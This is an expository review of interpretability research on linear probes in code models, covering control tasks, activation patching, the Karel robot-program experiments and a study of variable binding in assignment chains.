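# Linear probes of variable values in code models: do they find features the models compute and use?

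## What a probe reads, and what would show that the model uses it

Linear probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network's internal activity contains. A researcher records the numbers the network produces partway through its calculation and trains a very simple classifier to predict a chosen property from them. When the network is a code model (a language model that reads or writes computer programs), the property is usually a fact about a variable, such as its value after a given line, its sign, or its type. Programs suit the method because running them gives the right answer for every variable at every line, so nobody has to label the data by hand.

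Linear probes often recover variable values from a code model's activations, but it is less clear what this shows about the model, because researchers train the probe separately, after the model is trained. The probe may pick up information that the model only copied from the program text, or information that the model never uses, and it may compute part of the value itself.

### Activations, probes and interventions

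A program's state is the values of all its variables at a given point in execution. After `a = 3; b = a - 5`, the state is a = 3, b = −2. An abstract property is a fact about a variable that leaves out its exact value, for example that b is negative.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that split a text into tokens (a name, a digit, an operator) and process them through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the process as a running sum. Each token position has a vector x. In every layer an attention block brings in information from this and earlier positions, a feed-forward block then works on the one position alone, and both add their results to the vector:

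x_mid = x_old + Attention(x_old and the vectors at earlier positions)

x_new = x_mid + FeedForward(x_mid)

This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one token position after one layer is an activation, written h below. Each block only adds to the stream, so what an early layer adds can stay there to the end, even if no later layer uses it.

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regressor that predicts a chosen variable from such activations while the model itself stays frozen. For a property with several classes, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, use softmax(Ah + c), which written out is

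p(class k | h) = exp(w_k · h + c_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h + c_j).

Each class has its own weights w_k (a row of A) and bias c_k, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With two classes, the probe predicts one class if w · h + c is above zero and the other if it is below. For a numerical value, the probe is a regression, ẑ = w · h + c, which researchers fit by least squares and usually score by R², the share of the variation in the value that the prediction accounts for.

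A probe reads activations without changing them, so to learn whether the model relies on something, a researcher has to change an activation and watch the output. In activation patching, the researcher takes an activation from a donor run, say of a program with a = 9, puts it in the same place in a run with a = 3, and checks whether the output moves towards the donor's. Subspace patching swaps only the part of the activation that lies along chosen directions. It replaces h with h + P(h_donor − h), where P projects onto those directions, so the part of h orthogonal to them stays the same.

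Ablation removes a direction or a component instead of replacing it. For a direction w of length one, the new activation is h − (h · w)w, which has nothing left along w. However, Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that a new probe trained after such a deletion recovered the original accuracy, so deleting one direction does not test whether the model needs the property. In steering, the researcher pushes the output towards a target by adding a chosen direction v, scaled by a strength α, so that h becomes h + αv. Researchers sometimes take v from a probe (*Why Linear Interpretability Works*, 2026).

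### Present, computed, used

Suppose a probe recovers the sign of b. The weakest interpretation is that the sign is present, or decodable, which means that a probe can recover it from the activations better than a suitable baseline. The baseline might be guessing the most common class, probing an untrained network or, where the prompt already contains candidate answers, choosing one at random. A second claim is that the model computed the sign, which means that the model derived it rather than copying it from the prompt or leaving the derivation to the probe. A third is that the model uses the sign, which means that later layers rely on this information, so that changing it changes the output in the predicted way.

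These claims can't be ranked so that each implies the ones below it, because a model can use a value it didn't compute and compute a value it doesn't use. For example, a model that runs `a = 3; print(a)` uses the value of `a`, but the 3 was already in the text. A failed linear probe also doesn't show that information is missing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the activation may hold the information in a form that a linear probe cannot recover well.

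An arithmetic experiment illustrates that a probe can recover a value accurately without showing that the network uses it. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small transformers to take a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and to give the digit at that position when N is written in base B. The textbook method divides N by B to the power D, rounds down and takes the remainder modulo B. The networks answered 99.83% of held-out cases correctly, and linear probes at the token position of D recovered the rounded quotient with an R² of 0.96. A linear regression on N, B and D reached only 0.50, so the probes were not just reading a weighted sum of the three inputs. These results suggested that the networks followed the textbook method.

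Two further checks gave evidence against this. First, the intermediate quantities were already substantially decodable in networks with random weights, before any training. Second, Darade and Thorat patched what the output positions read from the position of D. A donor that differed only in N or only in B changed no answers, while a donor that differed only in D changed 99.84% of answers to the donor's. The quotient depends on all three numbers, so if the output positions had been reading it there, changing N or B would have changed answers too. The quotient is therefore present but unused on this route, which passes on only D. This finding covers one route, although a wider search of the network also found that N, B and D are carried mostly separately and combined late.

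Darade and Thorat also used ablation, but they added patching because blocking a route can put a network into a state that never arises in normal operation, so a fall in accuracy may reflect general damage. Patching keeps the rest of the computation intact and lets researchers predict which wrong answer should appear. The same reasoning applies to much of the work on code.

### Control tasks: how much of the accuracy belongs to the probe

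Natural language researchers encountered these problems before anyone probed code models for variable values. Hewitt and Liang studied probes on a standard task, predicting each word's part of speech from its activation in ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. They worried that a probe with enough capacity could learn the task from its training labels, regardless of what information the activations contained.

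To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang built a control task. They randomly assigned each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and used that label for the word in every sentence. ELMo was trained before these assignments existed and cannot have learned them, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

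A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, and the difference, 26.0 points, is its selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one can learn nearly arbitrary labels. The linear probe also learned many of the random labels. Accuracy and selectivity ranked ELMo's layers differently. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4), which suggests that they relied on word identity.

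*Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a field review, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to two current models. Its probes could use a state's position in a chain of reasoning as a shortcut, so the control labels depended on position instead of word. All 50 main probes beat a control that shuffled the real labels among states at the same position.

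Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) observes that the original design of control tasks suits properties of single words and that it is unclear how to extend it further. This matters for code, where the same token `b` stands for different values in different programs. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the premise that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it look unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can transmit the labels given the activations. This measure reflects both the probe's accuracy and the effort needed to extract the labels, and it needs less tuning. None of these papers has displaced control tasks as a check on memorisation, but a probe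 can pass that check by reading information that the model never uses afterwards.

### Properties that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested that possibility in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the test on tense, they kept only the training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, 69,652 of 392,702, so tense could not help to tell the answers apart. They built similar sets in which every subject was singular or every object was singular. They then froze each model and trained a probe to recover the property from new sentences in which it varied.

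The probes recovered tense with 72 to 83% accuracy, where guessing the majority class gives 50%. Probes did not do noticeably better on models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. For one recurrent model, the tense probe scored 82.93% after ordinary training and 82.79% after training on past tense alone. So the training task had not put tense into the activations.

Much of the probes' accuracy came from the models' starting word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to between 61 and 71%, still above 50% and about the same for both kinds of training set. In a synthetic version, the task was to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and an irrelevant letter c appeared at random in half of the strings. A probe could detect the c well above chance. Smaller models encoded less information about the c, which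 suggests that spare capacity is part of the explanation.

These were bag-of-words and recurrent models, and the probes had a hidden layer of 200 units, so the figures do not carry over to linear probes on transformers. Pretrained language models also differ in that they learn to predict all sorts of text, and it is hard to name a property that would be useless for every next token. For such models, it makes sense to ask whether a given output depends on the property. Answering that requires an intervention, which Belinkov, a co-author of the experiment, also recommends for measuring use.

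Researchers now widely accept that high probe accuracy does not show that a model uses the information the probe reads. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) states this as background and cites amnesic probing, a method by Elazar and colleagues that trains linear probes one after another and deletes what each one finds. According to Belinkov, they found that deleting information that probes read accurately did not necessarily reduce the model's performance much.

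Newer transformers show the same gap between what a probe can decode and what affects the model's output. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), relations between concepts were linearly decodable in four models, but in Qwen3 14B the directions often only weakly affected the words the model predicted. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) analyses a probe for true and false statements on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate features. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs. Ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

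### A sign that the probe can work out for itself

For example, suppose a model is given the program `a = 3; b = a - 5; print(a)`, along with versions that start from other values of a. Suppose also that its activation consists of two numbers, h = (a, a − 5), and that its output depends only on the first. For the program shown here, h = (3, −2).

A probe with weights (0, 1) and no bias gives the score −2, so it classifies b as negative. It is right for every starting value except a = 5, where b is zero. If we patch the second number from the a = 9 run, whose activation is (9, 4), into the original run, the activation becomes (3, 4). The probe switches to "positive", but the model still prints 3. If we patch the first number instead, the activation becomes (9, −2) and the model prints 9. The sign of b is therefore present in the activation, and the model has computed it, because −2 appears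 nowhere in the program text. But the model doesn't use the sign to produce its output.

If we remove the second number, the activation is just a, and no part of the model subtracts anything. A probe with weight 1 and bias −5 still gives 3 − 5 = −2 for the original program and 9 − 5 = 4 for the other, and its accuracy is still perfect. The probe does the subtraction, using the −5 it learned from its training labels.

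The trick works for any sum or difference. If the program sets b = a − 5, and a = u · h + c for some weights u and bias c, then b = u · h + (c − 5), so a probe can read b with the same weights and a different bias. If the program subtracts a varying number k instead of 5, and the activation also holds k, the probe can subtract its reading of k from its reading of a.

A control task would not reveal the problem. A linear probe on a single number can only set one threshold, so it could not memorise a random label for each value of `a`, and its selectivity would be high. Patching along the probe's direction would change the printed number, but only because that direction is the direction of `a`.

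Linear probes can decode a variable that a trained network does not use. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a small transformer to calculate (a² + b) mod 113, which does not require b². Linear probes still decoded b² with 100% accuracy. The network has a separate learned vector for each number, so a probe that can identify b can also be trained to map it to b². Their own method, circuit probing, searches the model's weights for a part that sorts inputs by a given variable. It reached 54.9% for b², where chance is 50%. A causal analysis found no role for b² at any stage of training. A control task should catch this particular case, because a probe can learn random labels for the values of b as easily as their squares.

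### The sign of a product

A researcher would like a property of a and b that a linear probe cannot construct from their separate values, by arithmetic or by lookup. One such property is the sign of a·b, which is positive when a and b have the same sign and negative when their signs differ. This makes it a form of the logical operation "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

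Suppose the activation is a sum of separate contributions from a and b. The score of any linear probe then has the form f(a) + g(b) + c, where f and g can be any functions. Take one positive and one negative value of each variable. To classify all four combinations correctly by whether the signs match, the probe must score above zero for (+, +) and (−, −), and below zero for (+, −) and (−, +). This is impossible because the scores in each pair add up to the same total, f(+) + f(−) + g(+) + g(−) + 2c, which would have to be both above and below zero.

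So at least one combination goes wrong. Three out of four is possible, for instance with the score a + b − 1:

| a | b | Sign of a·b | a + b − 1 | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | positive | 1 | positive |
| +1 | −1 | negative | −1 | negative |
| −1 | +1 | negative | −1 | negative |
| −1 | −1 | positive | −3 | negative (wrong) |

In practice, a fitted linear probe may do worse than this ceiling. When the four sign combinations are equally common, neither sign alone helps predict the sign of the product, so ordinary training has no gradient to follow. A quadratic probe can exceed the ceiling because it can also multiply parts of the activation together. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) found that a simple quadratic probe beat linear ones on a token-agreement task by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points of AUROC, a measure of how well a score separates two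 classes, in Pythia language models of several sizes. But a quadratic probe is the wrong tool for testing whether a model computes the sign of a product, because the probe can multiply a by b itself.

The product is a better test than the difference because a linear probe that combines separate readings of a and b can get at most three in four programs right on balanced data. If a probe scores well above that, something in the model must have combined a and b already. The data must be balanced because the limit rises to 95% if the three combinations that the probe can get right make up 95% of the programs.

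*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports the expected pattern in a small transformer that learned a rule whose result is the exclusive or of neighbouring bits. After layer 0, the neighbouring bits were partly decodable, but decoding of their exclusive or was at chance. After layer 1, a linear probe decoded the exclusive or with 98.4% accuracy, so the network combined the bits between the two layers. The difference a − 5 cannot show such a jump, because it becomes readable as soon as a does.

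*Compressed Computation* (2025) reports an observation by Marks that directions for the exclusive or of two input features are common in large language models, and argues from a toy network that reading them takes larger probe weights than reading the features themselves. In a LessWrong discussion of Marks's result, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one commenter suggests that these combinations may be by-products. If two features share some attention heads, each is represented slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe can read the difference. Another commenter tried the experiment on a different model and got above 90% accuracy for the separate features but at most 75% for their exclusive or, which is no better than the ceiling for a probe that reads only the separate features. If the first commenter's account is right, a probe that passes the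 product test has found a real mixture of the two features, but the mixture may still be a by-product, and only an intervention can show whether the output depends on it.

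## Robot programs: separating what the model encodes from what the probe works out

The product test works only for linear probes. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, developed a check that also works for larger probes. They trained a model on programs that steer a robot around a grid and probed it for the robot's position and direction. They then gave the programming language's commands new meanings, kept the model's activations the same, and measured how much worse a new probe did.

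The broader question was whether a model trained only to predict the next token of program text learns to represent what the programs do when they run. The sceptical view is that such a model learns only which tokens tend to follow others.

### The robot and the training text

Karel is a teaching language from Stanford in which a program controls a robot on a grid. Jin and Rinard used an 8 by 8 grid and five operations. Each square can hold the robot, an obstacle, some markers or nothing. `move` advances the robot one square in the direction it faces, unless an obstacle is in the way. `turnRight` and `turnLeft` rotate it by 90 degrees, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove a marker on its square. Their programs have no loops or conditions, so each program is a list of operations. Each operation produces one new program state, which is the whole grid, including the robot's position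 and direction.

Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 operations and ran each one on five random grids. Each training text consists of the five pairs of input and output grids, with one token per square, followed by the program. The texts include no intermediate states, which are the grids partway through a run.

The model has 350 million parameters and started from random weights. By the end of training, it wrote a program that correctly turned all five inputs into their outputs for 92.4% of new sets of examples. For the first half of training, this rate stayed around 10% and the programs were repetitive. At one point the model wrote nine `pickMarker` operations regardless of the prompt. The rate reached 25% three quarters of the way through training and rose above 90% in the last quarter.

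### What the probes predicted

Jin and Rinard used abstract interpretation, an idea from programming language theory, instead of trying to recover the whole grid. Abstract interpretation means running a program on coarse facts rather than exact values. The standard example is sign. If x is negative and y is positive, x·y must be negative. But the signs of x and y don't determine the sign of x + y, so an abstract interpreter has to return "unknown". It loses detail, but what it does report is always true of the exact run.

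For Karel, the abstract state consists of the robot's direction, its position relative to its starting square, and whether it is facing an obstacle. As the model wrote a program, Jin and Rinard recorded its activations before each operation and averaged them over all layers to get a vector of 1,024 numbers. They trained probes to predict the abstract state after that operation, so even the "current" state depends on an operation the model has not yet written.

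The experiment compared a linear probe with probes that had one and two hidden layers. Each probe's score is the geometric mean of its accuracies on the three features. At the end of training, the linear probe scored 63.2%, the probe with one hidden layer 79.1% and the probe with two 82.3%. Over the second half of training, the scores rose closely in step with the share of the model's programs that were correct, with an R² of 0.904, 0.886 and 0.821 respectively. That fits the idea that the model writes better programs because it tracks the robot, but the correlation rests on about ten snapshots of one training run, and many things improve together as a model trains.

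The raw scores are also hard to interpret because some answers are easy to guess. Four of the five operations leave the robot where it is. If all five were equally likely to come first, a probe that always answered "still on the starting square" would be right 80% of the time. The linear probe scored 85.0% on position after one operation. The comparison is rough because the model's own programs are not random.

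Jin and Rinard ruled out the explanation that the model only recalls states from its training data. Training programs had at least six operations, so the state after one to five operations never appeared as an output. The two-layer probe still recovered the direction at those steps with 87 to 89% accuracy. Recall may still play some part, because the linear probe's accuracy on direction jumped from 51.5% at step five to 59.9% at step six, the first step whose states appear in the training text.

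### The syntactic-record hypothesis

A more serious rival explanation, which Jin and Rinard call the syntactic-record hypothesis, is that the activations contain only the input grids and a list of the operations so far, and that the probe learns to execute the list from training on correct states. The states would then be decodable even if the model had computed none of them, as with the probe that itself subtracted 5.

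Control tasks can't test whether the model encodes the program state or the probe works it out. A control task would attach random features to each program state, and a probe would fail to predict them whether it had learned to execute operations or only read off the state. To separate these cases, the control has to keep the programs executable and change only what the operations do.

Jin and Rinard therefore reran the programs the model had written from the same starting grids, but with the meanings of the operations reassigned, which produced a new state after every operation. They then trained new probes to predict these new states from the original activations. If the activations encode only a list of operations, a probe should be able to execute the list as easily under the new meanings as under the old ones, and accuracy should not change. Accuracy should fall if the activations encode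 the robot's state under the original meanings, because that state is less useful for predicting the new states.

They tried two reassignments. The "flipped" meanings swap only `turnRight` and `turnLeft`. The "adversarial" meanings change every operation: `turnRight` moves the robot forward, `move` and `putMarker` turn it left, and `turnLeft` and `pickMarker` turn it right.

For example, a robot could start at (0, 0) facing north, with no obstacles nearby. The first coordinate is the number of squares east, and the second is the number of squares north.

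| Operation | Original meanings | Flipped meanings | Adversarial meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | (0, 0), east | (0, 0), west | (0, 1), north |
| `move` | (1, 0), east | (−1, 0), west | (0, 1), west |
| `turnLeft` | (1, 0), north | (−1, 0), north | (0, 1), north |
| `move` | (1, 1), north | (−1, 1), north | (0, 1), west |

All three columns use the same program text and activations and differ only in the probe's labels. The flipped path is the mirror image of the original, while the adversarial path has no such simple relation to it.

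Accuracy fell for every type of probe:

| Probe | Original | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Jin and Rinard conclude that the activations are not just a syntactic record and that the model represents some of the original meaning.

### Why stronger probes narrow the gap

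The flipped meanings lowered the linear probe's score by 5.9 points and the two-layer probe's by only 1.7. One reason is that a stronger probe can convert the original state into the flipped one. If the activations hold the robot's true position, the probe has to reflect it to get the flipped position, and the direction of the reflection depends on how the robot started. East and west change places if the robot started facing north or south, and north and south change places if it started facing east or west. The probe must therefore combine the starting direction with the current state as an exclusive or, which a linear probe cannot do if the activations encode the two separately. A probe with hidden layers can, so it could close most of the gap even if the model had computed the original state rather than the flipped one.

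A strong probe can also execute a list of operations. The two-layer probe scored 76.1% on the adversarial meanings, which were absent from the model's training. Nothing in that training would have led the model to compute those states, so the score must come from the probe's own computation and from answers that are easy to guess. The probe's 82.3% on the original meanings is therefore weak evidence about the model. The relevant evidence is how far the probe's score falls from the original meanings to the alternatives, which is 6.2 points for the adversarial meanings and 1.7 for the flipped ones.

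However, the gap does not shrink steadily. The one-layer probe has the largest drop in the table, 12.4 points on the adversarial meanings. The linear probe does poorly even on the original meanings, so its accuracy has less room to fall.

The statistical support is weakest for the two-layer probe, the most powerful of the three. Jin and Rinard tested whether each gap grew with the model's rate of correct programs over the second half of training. For the current state, the relation was significant for every probe under both the flipped and adversarial meanings, except for the two-layer probe under the adversarial meanings (p = 0.169).

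### A leak in the control, and a better version

The most detailed criticism of the control comes from its inventors. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, point out two flaws.

More importantly, the prompt contains the output grids, which Jin and Rinard produced with the original meanings. In the example above, the output grid would show the robot at (1, 1) facing north. A probe for the original meanings can read that final state from activations that merely copy the prompt, and the final state also narrows down the earlier ones. The grid is less useful to a probe for the flipped meanings, which has to predict (−1, 1) instead. So activations that only record the text could also produce a gap in accuracy between the two probes.

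The other flaw affects only the adversarial meanings. Under the original meanings, `putMarker` and `pickMarker` change neither the robot's position nor its direction. When they become turns, there are more changes of direction to track, so the lower accuracy may just reflect a harder task.

Another test in the original paper suggests that the leak matters. Jin and Rinard replaced the output grids with empty ones and gave the model programs instead of letting it write them. The linear probe's gap between the original and flipped meanings fell from 5.9 points to 0.4, and the two-layer probe's fell from 1.7 to 0.2. The adversarial gaps remained, at 7.0 and 12.5 points. However, prompts with empty outputs never occurred in training, so the model may have tracked the robot less well. The linear probe's score on the original meanings also fell, to 54.6%.

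For *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard trained a new model of the same size and rebuilt the control. They probed the model on random programs, so that its own choice of operations could not give the probe any information, and put a second copy of the input grid where the output grid would normally be. Under the new meanings, `turnRight` turns left, `turnLeft` moves forward and `move` turns right. This only swaps the names of the operations, so the new language is exactly as hard as the old one. Jin and Rinard prove that, under this condition, a positive gap means that at least some of the probe's accuracy comes from what the model learned in training.

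The gaps were positive for all three types of probe and smallest for the linear one. For states after 6 to 10 operations, which appeared as outputs in the training text, the gap was about 12 points for the one-layer probe and 15 for the two-layer probe. For earlier and later states, which never appeared there, the same probes had gaps of about 4 and 7 points respectively. Raw accuracy was higher on these unfamiliar states, with the two-layer probe scoring about 58% on them and 51% on the familiar ones. Raw accuracy alone would therefore have suggested that the model represented the unfamiliar states better.

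When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right, the gap was just noise around zero. They say this is because the mirror image is too similar to the original, and that one successful control is enough for their conclusion. But swapping only `move` and `turnLeft` gave almost the same gaps as rotating all three operations, so the evidence seems to come mainly from the difference between moving and turning. The drop under the flipped meanings in the first paper is now weak evidence, because it disappeared in both tests that hid the outputs.

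Jin's (2024) doctoral thesis, *On the Acquisition of Formal Semantics in Statistical Models of Language*, presents both versions of the control and maintains that the model learned to represent the hidden states. The rebuilt version supports this for part of the state. The gaps are too large for the probe alone to explain, and with the outputs hidden there is no final state to copy, which is evidence that the model computed something about the robot. The results don't show how much it computed, because a probe that can translate or execute makes the gap smaller than the model's real contribution. They also don't show where in the network this happens, because the activations are averages over all layers.

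### Computed does not mean used

These experiments do not test whether the model uses the representation, because none of them changes an activation and measures the effect on the model's output. Jin and Rinard intervene on the meanings of the operations, which changes the probe's labels but not the model's behaviour. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Rinard said that the results are consistent with the model using its representation of the robot, but "our experiments are not designed to answer this next question."

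There is good reason to expect that the model uses the robot's position to predict the next operation. If the robot is facing its goal from one square away, the next operation should be `move`, and a model that tracks the position could predict this. A researcher could test this by patching in the position from a run where the robot has already arrived and checking whether the model stops writing `move`.

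Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, make a similar distinction in general terms. They call a representation of the world "learned" if no equally simple probe could read it from the network's input, and "causal" if it helps determine the output. The Karel controls test something close to whether a representation is learned, but not whether it is causal.

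*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) lists the Karel experiment among studies that look for state inside a network, and proposes testing whether a network's knowledge of state amounts to a robust model of the world. It also cites work on networks trained on the board game Othello and on mathematics, which found separate rules of thumb instead of one coherent model. Such a network could still contain enough information about the state for a probe to score well.

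### From the grid to real software

Jin and Rinard also probed for states the program had not reached yet, but the results are thin evidence that the model plans ahead. Two operations ahead, the two-layer probe scored 77.3%, while someone who knew the current state perfectly and guessed that nothing would change would score 75.6%. One operation ahead, the same guess would score 83.9%, above the probe's 79.2%. The linear probe scored below the guess at both distances. The output grids were in the prompt here too, and they contain information about where the robot will end up.

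In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) cite the Karel work and ask both questions, about current and future states, for models that edit real software. They recorded 22,714 runs in which two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, searched code, changed it and ran tests. Linear probes on the residual stream predicted whether the current code passed its tests with an AUC of up to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Laguna-XS.2, the probes also predicted whether the code would pass 25 steps later, with an AUC of about 0.55 on one set of tasks and 0.65 on the other. At 50 steps, the AUCs were about 0.52 and 0.60.

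Silva and colleagues shuffled the labels as a control, which brought the probes down to 0.50. This shows that the information is present, but it does not separate the model's work from the probe's as reassigning meanings does. It also does not rule out copying, because the agents run tests as they go and the result may already be in the text the model has read. Predictions 50 steps ahead could partly reflect how hard the task looks, which would be informative even if the model represented nothing about its future edits. Silva and colleagues say they have not shown that the model uses this information, and they leave steering along the probes' directions to future work.

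## Chains of assignments: a failed probe beside successful patching

The Karel probes were fairly accurate, but nobody tested whether the model used the information the probes decoded. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) studied a model that looks up the values of variables. Their linear probe for the program state did badly, but patching the model's activations changed its answers as predicted.

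### The programs and the model

Each program consists of 16 assignments and a query on line 17. An assignment gives a variable either a digit or the value of an earlier variable. A shortened program might look like this:

```
b=8
q=b
d=2
z=q
e=d
#z:
```

The last line is a query for the value of z. Since z = q, q = b and b = 8, the answer is 8, and finding it takes three steps, or "hops". The lines for d and e form a distractor chain, which does not affect the answer. Distractors can also branch off the queried chain, as a line `k=q` would.

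The task needs no arithmetic, and the answer is always a digit from the prompt. But no line assigns 8 to z directly, so the model has to compute the link between the variable and its digit.

Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 programs and used 450,000 of them for training. Each line had a 30% chance of assigning a digit and otherwise assigned an earlier variable. Long chains were the most likely to grow, so most programs contained long distractor chains, and the model could not succeed by picking the digit at the start of the longest chain. Equal shares of the queries required one, two, three and four hops.

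The model has 37.8 million parameters, 12 layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers at each token. Every character is a separate token. Wu and colleagues trained the model from random weights on these programs alone. It answered more than 99.9% of queries correctly on new programs, and a second model trained without a tenth of the variable–digit combinations did about as well.

The model took time to learn the general method. For the first 800 training steps, it guessed digits and was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the model had learned to answer with the digit on line 1 or line 2, which often works because long chains tend to start near the top of the program. Accuracy rose to 99% and above only later.

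### A probe for all 26 variables at once

Wu and colleagues tested whether the model runs the program line by line and stores the updated state at the end of each line. They trained a linear probe for each layer on the activations at the newline tokens. From a single vector, the probe had to predict the value of all 26 letters, each of which could be one of the ten digits or "unassigned".

The probe on layer 6 did best, getting 30.87% of assigned variables right and the whole state right 8.90% of the time. The probe on layer 1 scored 21.28% and 7.71%, and the probe on layer 12 scored 28.51% and 8.77%.

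Getting the whole state right is hard. A probe that was right 95% of the time on each of 16 variables, with independent errors, would get all 16 right only 44% of the time. Even so, 8.90% is very low. If the score is an average over all 16 line ends, a probe that was right only at the end of line 1, when just one variable has a value, would score 6.25%.

Wu and colleagues give no baseline for the 30.87%. A rough calculation from their sampling rates, ignoring the balancing by number of hops, suggests that guessing at random among the digits already in the program would be right about 26% of the time after the last line. It would be right about 38% of the time over all line ends, because early lines offer fewer digits to choose from. The probe's task was slightly harder, since it also had to predict which letters had a value at all. But the score gives no reason to think that the probe identified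 which digit belonged to which variable, because a rough record of the digits seen so far could produce the same result.

So the probe did not show that the program state is present at the line ends. Still, the model must link variables to digits somehow, because it answers 99.9% of queries correctly.

### Following a changed number

Wu and colleagues used activation patching to look for that link. For each program, they made a donor program that differed only in the digit at the start of the queried chain. In the example above, the donor might begin with `b=3` instead of `b=8`. Any difference between the two runs must come from that digit. They took the donor's residual stream at one token, before one layer, substituted it into the original run, and checked whether the model answered 3. They repeated this for every token and layer.

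Swapping the vector at the `8` before the first layer has to work, because it amounts to editing the program. Swapping the vector at the final colon after the last layer also has to work, because it replaces the answer. Successful patches at the layers in between are informative because they show where the number is at each stage.

In a program with the chain b = 8, q = b, z = q, the successful patches were on the right-hand sides of those three lines and on the query. The number appears first at the `8`, then at the `b` in `q=b`, the `q` in `z=q`, the `z` in the query, and finally the colon, where the model gives its answer. The right-hand side is a sensible place for the number because each token in this model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the `b` in `q=b` is the first token with access to both the name on the left and the variable to look up.

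Each attention block has eight heads, which independently copy information forward from earlier positions. Wu and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, using programs whose answer came after line 2. For the first hop, head 5 in layer 6 (written 6.5) mattered most, and 7.7 had a smaller effect. Heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 carried out most of the second and third hops, and 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 brought the number to the output position. Head 8.3 takes part in both the second and third hops, which suggests that the model represents the number similarly at each stop.

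These patches are good evidence of use because they predict which wrong answer the model will give. With four hops, however, the signal disappears after the right-hand side of the second line in the chain, although the model still answers correctly.

A failed patch does not show that the model doesn't use a token, for much the same reason that a failed probe does not show that information is missing. The two programs differ only in one digit, so if a token later in the chain holds only a reference, such as "z depends on b", its activation is the same in both runs and swapping it changes nothing. The number may also reach the query by two routes, in which case replacing it on only one of them isn't enough.

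Some evidence suggests that the model passes on references as well as numbers. It was trained on programs with at most four hops but accurately answered programs with up to 13, as long as the answer was not on the first two lines. It has only 12 layers, so it cannot have handled 13 hops by moving the number one hop per layer. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that, for a related lookup task, the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of hops.

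The method doubles the distance at every layer. Each line first points one hop back. It then copies the reference held by the line it points to, so it points two hops back, and further layers extend this to four, eight and sixteen. Four rounds of doubling would be enough for 13 hops. Sanford and colleagues found that transformers trained on their task learned something similar. Doubling would also let the number skip some lines of the chain, which could explain the lost signal, but Wu and colleagues did not test for doubling.

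### The shortcut for answers on line 1

The model never stopped using its early shortcut of answering with the digit on line 1. In programs with two or more hops whose answer is on line 1, the first layer moves the digit directly to the final colon instead of passing it along the chain. Patching the colon at layer 2 changed the answer in more than 80% of such programs throughout the rest of training. The shortcut for line 2 faded as the general method developed.

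The model must somehow detect when line 1 is the wrong answer, or it could not reach 99.9% accuracy. Wu and colleagues say the general method overrides the shortcut when needed, but they do not explain how.

The shortcut makes the model less reliable on programs of other lengths. When Wu and colleagues tested programs of 2 to 25 lines, accuracy stayed high for answers on line 2 or later, but for answers on line 1 it fell sharply in programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. A probe that read the correct answer at the colon could not have revealed this difference, because both methods put the same digit there on programs of the usual length.

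### Directions for numbers and names

Linear classifiers did better on the right-hand sides. Wu and colleagues used principal component analysis to rewrite the 512 numbers of each activation as 256 components, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They then trained one classifier to predict the digit on the right of a line and another to predict the variable name on the left. Training penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes the weights of unhelpful components to zero. This left 10 components for digits and 26 for names.

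They then swapped only these components between the original and donor runs. The swap succeeded in 92.17% of cases for the digit and 87.08% for the name. The model therefore uses information in the directions the classifiers found.

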